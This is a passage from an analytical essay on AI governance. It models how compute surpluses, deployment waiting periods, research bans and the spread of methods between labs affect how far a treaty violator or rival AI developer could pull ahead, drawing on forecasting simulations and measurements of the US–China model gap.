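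dg/dt = g × (h − g)

When the developer loses nine-tenths of its chips, T and g both fall tenfold. But the developer keeps the model it has already trained, and its software keeps improving. Since h is now larger than g, progress speeds up again until the two are equal. With T constant, h is the rate at which software improves, so in the long run the slowdown depends on how much the cut slows software research.

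Call the final slowdown N and the compute elasticity of research ε. The cut slows research by a factor of 10^ε directly. There is also an indirect effect. With less training compute, the developer needs better software to reach any given capability, by a factor of 10/N, and better software is harder to improve further. If β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, then

N = 10^ε × (10/N)^β

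which gives

N = 10^((ε + β)/(1 + β))

With ε at 0.4 and β at 1, N is 10^0.7, or about 5, so the developer progresses at about a fifth of its former speed. If ideas hardly got harder to find, the slowdown would be 2.5-fold. If ideas got harder to find extremely fast, software could not make up for lost training compute, and the slowdown would be tenfold.

Simulations with the AI Futures Project's model, adapted to this equation, gave a median slowdown of about 6 during the period when AI takes over AI research, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A cut two years before coding was fully automated gave about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

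A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut means that the speed of overall progress varies with compute to the power 0.78. The same formula gives the benefit of a surplus, if the exponent stays constant over the whole range:

| Compute margin | Faster progress at the median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15% | 10% to 18% |
| 2 | 72% | 46% to 87% |

A party that starts using 20% more compute would at first progress 20% faster. This advantage would then settle at about 15%, as training outpaced software improvements.

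These figures are probably somewhat high if AI labour can replace experiments, because the simulations assume that it mostly can't. But the equation understates the value of a surplus by treating all of a developer's training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes have to start again with a new model, and a party with fewer chips then takes longer to rebuild what it had.

### The range of elasticities

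Companies' spending also gives a clue to how much research depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' pay. If compute accounted for the rest, 1% more compute would raise research effort by about two-thirds of a percent. Research speed would rise by less, since extra effort has diminishing returns. If doubling effort makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, the compute elasticity of research speed is about 0.4, the same as the AI Futures Project's figure.

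The plausible values and what they imply for a surplus are:

| Assumption | Compute elasticity of research | Speed gain at a margin of 1.2 | Speed gain at a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour replaces experiments, so extra chips only add AI researchers | 0.3 | 6% | 23% |
| Surveys and interviews used by the AI Futures Project | 0.4 | 8% | 32% |
| Square-root rule, as in Gan's model | 0.5 | 10% | 41% |
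| AI does all research, and chips supply both labour and experiments | 0.75 | 15% | 68% |
| Experiments are the only limit | 1 | 20% | 100% |

While people still do a substantial part of the research, the most reasonable range for the elasticity of research speed to compute is 0.4 to 0.5, so a 20% compute surplus makes research 8 to 10% faster. With full automation, the elasticity probably rises towards 0.75, because the surplus then runs AI researchers as well as experiments. It could also be close to 1, but that would mean experiments had become the bottleneck, and a treaty violator could then not speed up much further without more chips.

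## What the research loop does to a lead between two developers

The research loop can accelerate one developer's progress, but a rival with the same technology has a loop too. Whether the leader pulls away depends on how the two loops differ and on whether one measures the lead in months or in capability.

### Two developers on the same loop

Suppose two developers have equal numbers of chips, neither learns from the other, and the same growth law describes both. Under that law, the speed of progress depends only on how good a developer's software already is. A developer that starts d months late therefore reaches each stage d months after the leader. If the leader's software efficiency after t months is A(t), the follower's is A(t − d). The lead in time stays d months for as long as both keep going, whatever the value of r.

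The capability gap behaves differently. As a ratio, it is A(t) / A(t − d), the leader's improvement over the past d months. The gap widens if progress is accelerating, stays the same if progress is steady, and narrows if progress is slowing.

In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, r was 1.2, β was 1 and the first doubling took three months. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.2, which means that A^(−0.2) falls by an equal amount each month. It starts at 1 and reaches zero after 23.2 months (23.18 before rounding), so

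A = (1 − t/23.2)^(−5)

The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's software is when the follower starts three months late.

| r | Month 3 | Month 12 | Month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (fading) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 (steady) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 (accelerating) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 28 |

Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the same race, because one measures the lead in months and the other in capability. The leader stays three months ahead throughout, while its capability advantage grows from twofold to 28-fold.

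A 28-fold gap corresponds to about one year of progress at the 2025 pace on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, if software gains count the same way as training compute. The leader could instead use the efficiency to run many more AI workers on each chip, which might matter more.

The gap eventually closes again because software can improve only so far, and a follower three months behind reaches that limit three months after the leader. An accelerating loop therefore gives the leader a large but brief advantage late in the race.

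A one-off compute surplus moves the cheating party slightly ahead in the research loop. Suppose it uses 20% more compute for a single training run, and the better model helps research as much as a 20% gain in software efficiency would. Without extra compute, the loop initially takes 0.8 months to produce that gain, so the cheating party stays 0.8 months ahead. In the accelerating case, its capability advantage grows from a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 after a year and 4.5 after 20 months.

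### A surplus that lasts

A cheat that keeps its extra chips gains something every month. Let α now stand for the compute elasticity of research, and let the cheat have m times its rival's compute throughout. Its research then runs m^α times as fast at every stage of the loop, so it needs only T/m^α months to get where its rival gets in T months. After T months its lead is

lead in time = T × (1 − m^(−α))

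For a stretch of 18 months, the lead in months is:

| Compute margin | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 9.0 |

An elasticity of about 0.5 suits research in which people still do much of the work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.45, which would make a 20% compute surplus worth 1.4 months.

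The formula doesn't contain r, so as long as α stays the same, a cheat with a margin of 1.2 gains between two and three days a month whether the loop is accelerating or fading. The lead in time grows linearly, so by this measure the surplus does not compound.

A small compute advantage can produce a large capability gap, provided that the research loop accelerates strongly and both developers are far along it. After 18 months with a margin of 1.2 and α at 0.5, the cheat's software is 1.2 times as efficient as its rival's if r is 0.8, 1.5 times if r is 1, and 7.5 times if r is 1.2. In the accelerating case, where r is 1.2, even a margin of 1.1 makes the cheat's software 2.5 times as efficient.

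In this example, the lasting surplus overtakes the one-off surplus after nine or ten months. This would happen sooner if software improved faster, because a one-off surplus would then amount to a shorter lead.

The same arithmetic gives a much longer lead when the difference in hardware is large. In the Forethought essay *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack argues that this matters more than a head start of a few months, because better AI increasingly turns compute into research speed. With α at 0.5, nine times the compute makes research three times as fast, which gives a 12-month lead after 18 months. A 20% compute surplus gives a lead about an eighth as long over the same period.

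An estimate from a proposal to slow down American companies offers a check on the formula. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies devote at most 15% of their compute to improving AI capabilities, compared with 64% in its example of a company without a limit. It roughly estimates that the limit, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Going from 64% to 15% cuts the compute for this work about 4.3-fold, so with α between 0.4 and 0.5 a developer would take 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to make the same progress. If the unrestricted loop took a year, the delay would be 9 to 13 months, close to the paper's estimate.

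### Research with older models

A developer can also lose speed by using worse AI researchers, and several people simulated this in late 2026. In November, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a substantially better model before using it to develop more capable ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a version in which the developer may keep training a model during the wait but may use it only for safety tests.

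The simulations all use the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the automation of research into three stages:

1. AI takes over coding, until it could replace a developer's entire coding staff.
2. AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. An AI that has got this far is a superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, and the developer no longer needs human researchers.
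3. AI keeps improving itself. It becomes at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone that the group calls TED-AI, and then superintelligent. A superintelligence is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional.

The speed of the third stage depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Some simulated runs go from SAR to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and reaching superintelligence requires more chips.

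*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses this model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay ASI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's own medians, which are smaller but refer to earlier milestones.

| Restriction | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
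|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 2 months | 3.5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait cover 60 to 90 days, and a 90-day wait would delay TED-AI by up to about five months. Lifland also assumes that the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, and calls this generous. The two sources agree more closely than they appear to from their headlines, because the delay keeps growing as the loop proceeds and superintelligence is the last of the three milestones.

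Gould and Bostock found these delays disappointingly short. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. In a contest between two developers, though, it is striking that a 14-day wait delays progress by 37 days.

### Why a wait costs more than its own length

Take the simplest steady loop, in which software improves at a rate proportional to the efficiency of the AI doing the research. Without a wait, its efficiency doubles every three months. With a wait of d months, the researchers always use a model that is d months old, and if g is the new growth rate,

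g = g₀ × e^(−g × d)

where g₀ is the growth rate without the wait. A 14-day wait lowers the speed of progress to 91% of what it was, and a 60-day wait lowers it to 72%. A year's worth of progress then takes 1.2 months longer with the shorter wait and 4.7 months longer with the longer one. The simulations gave 1.2 and 4.1 months. The match is partly luck, since the full model is much more complicated, but the mechanism is the same.

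For short waits, the delay in this loop comes to roughly

delay = d × ln(total gain in software efficiency)

A year at the original speed improves efficiency 16-fold, and ln(16) is 2.8, so each day of waiting sets the developer back nearly three days. It loses a little time at every stage because its tools are outdated. Long waits cause slightly less delay per day of waiting, since models also go out of date more slowly when progress is slower.

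This makes a delay in getting newer models a lasting handicap, much like having fewer chips. In the same loop, if α is 0.5, working with models about two weeks old puts a developer's research at about the same disadvantage as facing a rival with 20% more compute. Going by Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days, a lasting 20% compute surplus should bring a developer to superintelligence very roughly five weeks before its rival.

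A shortage of chips slows research from the first day, while a wait before using new models slows it more as models improve faster, because a two-week-old model is then further behind. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates limits on research compute as about as good as waits, or slightly better, and considers a combination ideal, because the slowdown would then start at once and last.

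### Why a single delay costs so little

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the longest part of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lifland, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though the group thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Under the constant-lead result, Anthropic would have lost exactly six weeks if it had stopped all work for six weeks. But its researchers kept working with the models they already had, so the pretraining run will start later but with better methods.

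In the earlier equation, effective compute grows at the rate dE/dt = T × A, where T is yearly training compute and A is software efficiency. The loss can be small because this rate increases as T and A rise. A developer that stops training for six weeks loses 42 days of growth at the present rate. If the rate is 20 times higher by the time the developer nears a dangerous capability, it can make up the loss in 42/20 days, or about two days.

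A one-off surplus in training loses value for the same reason. The 0.8-month lead calculated earlier assumed that the better model brought forward all later research. If the model did not speed up research at all, the extra training would soon be worth no more than a few days. A developer that uses its surplus once should therefore expect its lead to fade or, at best, stay constant, and its lead in time will grow only if it keeps cheating.

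One-off gains and losses would fade more slowly under a treaty, because T is capped and only A can grow. If A has tripled by the time a developer reaches the milestone, six weeks of lost training still delay it by 14 days.

### How reliable the simulations are

The AI Futures Project's model did badly in its most recent test. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that the speed-up had reached 1.7. All of them now expect SAR in 2027. In the simulated runs that match the measured speed-up, the median date for SAR is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

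Critics have found other weak points. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that one poorly measured setting, how quickly longer tasks become easier for AI, can move the predicted full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) divides research taste into the skill of getting results from small experiments to carry over to large ones and the skill of choosing measurements that reflect real value. The second is harder to train because nobody can quickly check the answer. If AI improves at it only a sixth as fast as at the first, TED-AI arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027.

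These errors matter a great deal for forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, but less for the size of a lead. The lead from a lasting surplus depends on α, m and the time that has passed, while the delay from a short wait depends mostly on how much software improves in total. If the loop runs twice as fast as expected, T is halved, and so is the surplus's lead in calendar months.

### From one company to two treaty parties

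The simulations compare the same company with and without a restriction. The result represents a lead over a rival only if the two are otherwise identical and learn nothing from each other. In practice, followers learn from leaders. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. A treaty violator that hides its work denies its followers most of that help.

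The simulated companies also get more chips every year, and according to ronbodkin, their compute grows by about 180% a year, or nearly threefold. A compute cap would stop that growth and slow the research loop. If the parties then needed five years to make the progress they would otherwise have made in 18 months, a 20% surplus kept up throughout would give a lead of 5.2 months instead of 1.6. Inspectors would also have more time to detect the cheating.

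Leads grow much larger when the two parties run different loops. An agreement might forbid using models above a certain capability for AI research, a rule that elifland and romeo call a freeze. Suppose that both sides have equal chips and the accelerating loop from the first example, but only one keeps to the freeze. The compliant side's AI researchers never get better, so its software improves by the same absolute amount each month. The other side's lead is 2.5 months after half a year, 6.8 months after a year and 11.7 months after 18 months, so the lead in time does compound, even without extra compute.

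If the compliant party has stopped capability research, as the MIRI draft requires, the cheating party's lead grows by a month every month even without a compute surplus. At α = 0.5, a 20% surplus adds only about 1.7 months of progress to that lead over 18 months.

Negotiators worried about a compounding lead thus have more to fear from a breach of the rules on research and model use than from a small excess of chips. On Gould and Bostock's figures, if only one side kept a 60-day wait, the other would reach superintelligence about four months earlier. Gaining the same lead with extra chips over 18 months would take a margin of about 1.7.

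### A model of lasting economic dominance

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies, over periods of decades. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following bloc that can both build AI able to do any human work. The model tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Those gaps determine how much richer the leader is, and the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware.

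The core of the model consists of two equations. Let X be the technology gap and Z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale, so that zero means parity. Once the initial head start is over,

dX/dt = a × X + b × Z

dZ/dt = p × X + q × Z

If a is negative, the follower catches up in technology through imitation and its own research. At −0.14, half of the gap disappears in about five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build better AI, so the gap adds to its own growth. The coefficient b measures how much the technology improves with wider use, for instance because use supplies data, and p measures how much use widens as the technology improves. Sytsma assumes that q is always negative, because followers eventually adopt what leaders use.

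As long as hardware is plentiful, the blocs converge if a + q is negative and a × q is greater than b × p. In one of Sytsma's examples, called the scaling wall, a and q are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and p is 0.1. The product of the terms that close the gap, a × q, is 0.0625, and the product of the terms that widen it, b × p, is 0.005, so the lead disappears. In another example, a and q are both −0.2 and b and p are both 0.9. Here a × q is 0.04 and b × p is 0.81, so the blocs diverge even though each gap would shrink on its own. A positive a always leads to divergence.

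When hardware is scarce, the leader can use more AI only by getting more chips, which slows it at first. But if it spends enough of its extra income on chips, and wider use of AI improves its technology enough, the shortage eventually prevents the poorer follower from catching up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months, drawing most of the coefficients at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, and the length of the head start made almost no difference to that share. However, a longer head start made extreme divergence more likely. When investment responded quickly to profits, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one. When investment responded slowly, the figures were 39% and 58%. In the other runs that diverged, the leader was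 on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for a, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of the draws were therefore positive, which means those runs assumed a self-reinforcing lead. Of these roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 (78%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. The simulations show what follows if AI lets leaders pull away from followers, but they are not evidence that it will. Sytsma presents them as a map of possible outcomes under deep uncertainty, not a forecast.

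A positive a may look inconsistent with a lead that stays constant in months, but the two fit together. For two developers on the same loop, a small capability gap grows as if

a = (λ − β) × growth rate of software

In the accelerating example, λ − β is 0.2 and software starts with a growth rate of 2.6 a year, so a is about 0.5, the top of Sytsma's range. With Forethought's gentler exponents of 0.3 and 0.25, a is about 0.14. In both cases the blocs diverge in capability, as Sytsma defines it, while the follower stays exactly the same number of months behind. Sytsma holds the value of a fixed over time, but in an accelerating loop it rises with the growth rate.

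The gap in the RAND model also widens slowly compared with the months that concern a treaty's inspectors. In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold income gap is about ten years when better AI directly speeds up AI progress, though some runs take as little as three. The median is 14.5 years when the gap comes only from wider use and investment.

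A compute cap that holds would stop the leader from using its income to buy more chips, removing one of the model's routes to dominance. Suppose the cheat's hardware advantage stays at 20%, that this also limits how much more widely it can use AI, and that b is 0.5, the middle of Sytsma's range. If a is −0.14, the technology gap is 13% after 18 months and eventually levels off at about 1.9-fold. If a is 0.5, the gap is only 23% after 18 months but nearly eightfold after five years.

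## Why rivals have stayed within months of each other

American developers have several times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, ten times as much by some counts, yet their best public models are only months ahead. Most current estimates put the lead at three to nine months. If a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of that size, and the lead rises with the logarithm of the advantage, as in the earlier surplus calculation, a 20% advantage gives a lead of only one to three weeks.

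The American lead over China has not grown the way the gap in compute would suggest. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If each side had to make all its own discoveries, the lead would have grown by almost half a month every month, or about ten months since January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that R1, released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 130 days behind the best public closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026.

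### How far apart the developers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. The best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison also roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

Raschka measures an open model's lag by finding when a public closed model first scored as high on an index of many benchmarks. Between releases, the lag grows by a day each day, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3. The lag also depends on which release date is used. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23, 12 days before it published the weights. On October 23, the company was only 52 days behind.

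Epoch AI measures the lag with its own capabilities index and averages it over several months. Barry estimates the lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does so separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from those with secret questions. Dan Wang estimates the gap between American and Chinese labs in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* but doesn't explain how he reached his estimate.

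| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability, average since January | 4 |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
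| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | American and Chinese labs | 6–9 |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that the general indexes make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or because its questions turn up in the training data, and the model then does worse on tests it has not seen. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. On the other hand, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models closed. If so, comparisons based on open models make China look further behind than it is.

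Estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. By one count, it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds instead that it was widest, at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3, which came out a month before R1, and has since narrowed to between two and three and a half months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored V3 almost level with GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old. V3 was therefore about seven or ten months behind, depending on the tests, but none of these estimates puts the leaders more than ten months ahead.

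The top developers within the United States are even closer together. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, and Google was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. But not every American developer is near the frontier. American export controls don't stop Amazon from buying chips, yet its best open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out in December, almost three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

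### The difference in compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap between individual sites or companies can be larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

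National totals exaggerate China's handicap, because no American developer has the whole country's chips. The AI Futures Project estimated in its defence of an earlier forecast that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled most of its chips, it could put 10% of the world's compute into one project, against perhaps 15 to 20% for the leading American company. The group therefore expected China to stay three to six months behind despite having a fifth of America's compute. Heim adds in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with fewer chips can still train one excellent model, but it can't run as many copies or test as many ideas.

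Parrack's ratio of 3.5 is therefore better than the national ratio for comparing research projects. If both sides had the same algorithms and effective compute grew 10- to 50-fold a year, a 3.5-fold difference in training compute would give a lead of about four to six and a half months, and a tenfold difference would give about seven to twelve. The measured gaps mostly fall in or below these ranges. Followers have stayed close mainly by keeping their algorithms about as good as the leaders', so the remaining lag comes mainly from the difference in compute.

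This slightly weakens the sceptics' calculation. If a 3.5-fold advantage gives a lead of three to nine months, a 20% advantage gives two to six weeks instead of one to three. That lead is still short, but it will stay short only if methods keep spreading.

### How methods spread

**Publication** lets developers learn from each other. They release papers, model cards (documents describing a new model) and sometimes the model itself. The AI Futures Project calls algorithmic secrets "leaky" partly because outsiders can learn a lot by reading these or talking to a model. The leaders learn from the followers too. Any American lab could adopt DeepSeek's innovations, which include MLA, a method that reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a cheaper way to train a model by trial and error. Epoch AI points out that when an improvement helps both sides equally, a tenfold compute gap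 stays tenfold.

**Staff** take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Companies hire their rivals' researchers at higher salaries and then question them about technical secrets, according to the AI Futures Project. But this does more to keep American companies close to one another than to help China catch up. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, Epoch AI reports, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Better access to chips also attracts them.

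**Knowing that something is possible** helps a follower decide where to put its effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first one did. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though the team had little public information.

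Even a follower that knew exactly what to do would need time to do it. A new training run might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Copying also doesn't replace research, since MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

**Distillation** here means training a weaker model on large numbers of answers from a stronger one. It can save much of the compute needed for narrow tasks. When DeepSeek trained smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family on R1's outputs, the models reached scores on a mathematics benchmark that would otherwise have taken orders of magnitude more initial training. On a test of graduate-level science, the saving was only severalfold.

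Distillation requires only a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. But small models learn less from distillation. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6%, and the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. Distilled models can also do better on benchmarks than in general use, and good reasoning usually requires large-scale training by trial and error as well as imitation.

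Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold compute gap but not all of it. If distillation were worth a fourfold increase in compute, the gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, and the lag would be about three to five months at the growth rates above. That is close to the measured lag on general benchmarks, though the factor of four is only a guess.

A follower can also use **the leader's model as a research assistant**. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their own AI research. If so, followers have benefited from the leaders' automation, which would help explain why they did not fall far behind as AI's role in research grew in 2026.

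### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Anthropic attributes Chinese labs' ability to stay close to American ones to China's talent, its use of smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and "distillation attacks", in which labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It argues that blocking the illicit access to chips and models could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the models that Chinese labs copy and competes with those labs for customers. Even so, it presents distillation as one of several causes.

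Moonshot denies that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, owed its success to distillation, and credits changes to the model's architecture and training. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) sees K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation, because Moonshot improved on K3 after American companies had tightened their defences. This is reasonable evidence that distillation isn't the only source of progress. It doesn't show that distillation contributes little, because Moonshot could have used data collected earlier, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the new defences work.

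A better test has been under way since November, when, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Washington and American labs moved simultaneously against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine. If the gap stays the same despite effective enforcement, Chinese developers must be getting most of their progress from their own research and from what others publish. If it widens, it will be hard to tell whether losing the chips or losing the models' outputs slowed them more.

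### What happens when the leader is secret

Most of these channels work because leaders want customers and recognition. A developer that secretly exceeds the treaty limit gives its rival no model to distil or use as a research assistant, and no announcements to learn from. Staff are also unlikely to move freely between the two sides.

The nearest thing to a test is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. It was the first model to show a strong ability to build complete cyberattacks by itself. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that a Chinese open-weight model had this ability too, so restricting access held it back for only about five months. But Anthropic had publicly described what Mythos Preview could do and had released a strong public model, Claude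 Fable 5, in June, and a treaty violator would do neither of these things.

Spying might make up for some of what the rival loses. Parrack argues that America's lead is illusory if China can steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, and that American labs are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state. A secret government project would presumably have better security than a company with millions of customers. But the AI Futures Project points out that many researchers would quit if their government tightened security by isolating them on a military base without phones.

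Losing these channels would matter less to a compliant treaty party than to a Chinese lab today. Diffusion has been helping followers overcome having several times less compute than the leader, whereas the compliant party would have only a sixth less than the cheater. On the figures used earlier, a cheater with 20% more compute would lead by only about 1.6 months after 18 months of research, even if the two sides learned nothing from each other.

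The lead could be longer if methods spread only one way. Suppose the agreement permits research and both sides do equal amounts, but the rival publishes everything and the cheat publishes nothing. The cheat can then use twice as much research as its rival. In the earlier examples, doubling research effort made progress 1.23 to 1.5 times as fast, which would put the cheat three to six months ahead after 18 months. That lead is two to four times what it gains from the chips, but it is an upper limit, because a party that is ahead will already have made many of the discoveries its rival publishes. The rival could end this advantage by keeping its work secret, though both sides would then progress more slowly.

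A single important discovery is a bigger danger. Other labs copied o1 within months of seeing it, but if OpenAI had kept the model secret, they would have had to find the idea themselves. Several companies were already working on reasoning, so they would probably have found it before long. There is much less evidence on how long a rival takes to find an idea that nobody else has shown to work.

### The record and full automation

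Every developer in these lag measurements still relies on people for part of its research. Epoch AI calls automation a wildcard because companies with more compute can run more of the best automated researchers, and so could pull ahead even if the compute gap stays the same. Anthropic goes further, saying that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", though its argument is about a country with roughly ten times its rival's compute.

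Automation would also change how methods spread. Human researchers leak methods when they talk to people at other labs or change jobs, and this would happen less as AI systems replace them. Automated researchers could also rebuild a published method much faster than a human team, which would shorten the delay between learning of an idea and using it. Theft would become more valuable, because the stolen weights of an automated researcher would give the thief a whole research staff, limited only by the chips available to run it.

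If progress sped up, the same lag in months would also mean a wider capability gap. Epoch AI found that the average lag of four months in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were twice as fast, a four-month lag would correspond to 16 points.

### What a research ban does to catching up

The MIRI draft would stop the flow of methods between the parties and also ban most of the research that produces them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment to cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to about 1 to 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. Tens of thousands of people may have the relevant skills. If 20,000 do, the remaining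 effort would equal the work of 200 to 2,000 of them.

Progress would fall by less than effort, because a smaller field duplicates less work. If doubling effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast, cutting effort to 1–10% of its former level would slow progress to 6–25% of its old pace. Algorithms that had tripled in efficiency each year would then improve by 7–32% a year. At that rate, a party would need 8 to 32 months to make up for a 20% compute surplus.

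The ban would also slow a violator, which would have no new papers to read and would have to rely on a small team's discoveries. But this protection depends on researchers being people, who can be imprisoned. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A violator with a capable model would then need compute but hardly any human experts, and the estimate of 1 to 10% could be far too low for its secret programme.

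Inspectors could still limit where a cheat used its discoveries. Scher's list of 28 measures includes reviewing training on monitored chips for undeclared methods. Suppose a cheat has hidden chips that provide 20% as much compute as an agreement's training cap allows. If the review works, the cheat can use secret methods only on those hidden chips. The secret methods would have to be five times as efficient as the declared ones for the hidden chips to train a model as good as the declared chips can. At a threefold improvement a year, that would take about 18 months. But reviewers would have to recognise new methods in unfamiliar code, and Scher warns that improvements to training data could be hard to detect.

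### Making all research public

Plan A instead lets both sides see all AI research. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose writers include someone who works at METR, describes this "total research transparency" as the plan's central mechanism. Roughly, everyone can see whatever any one AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and can run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data stay protected.

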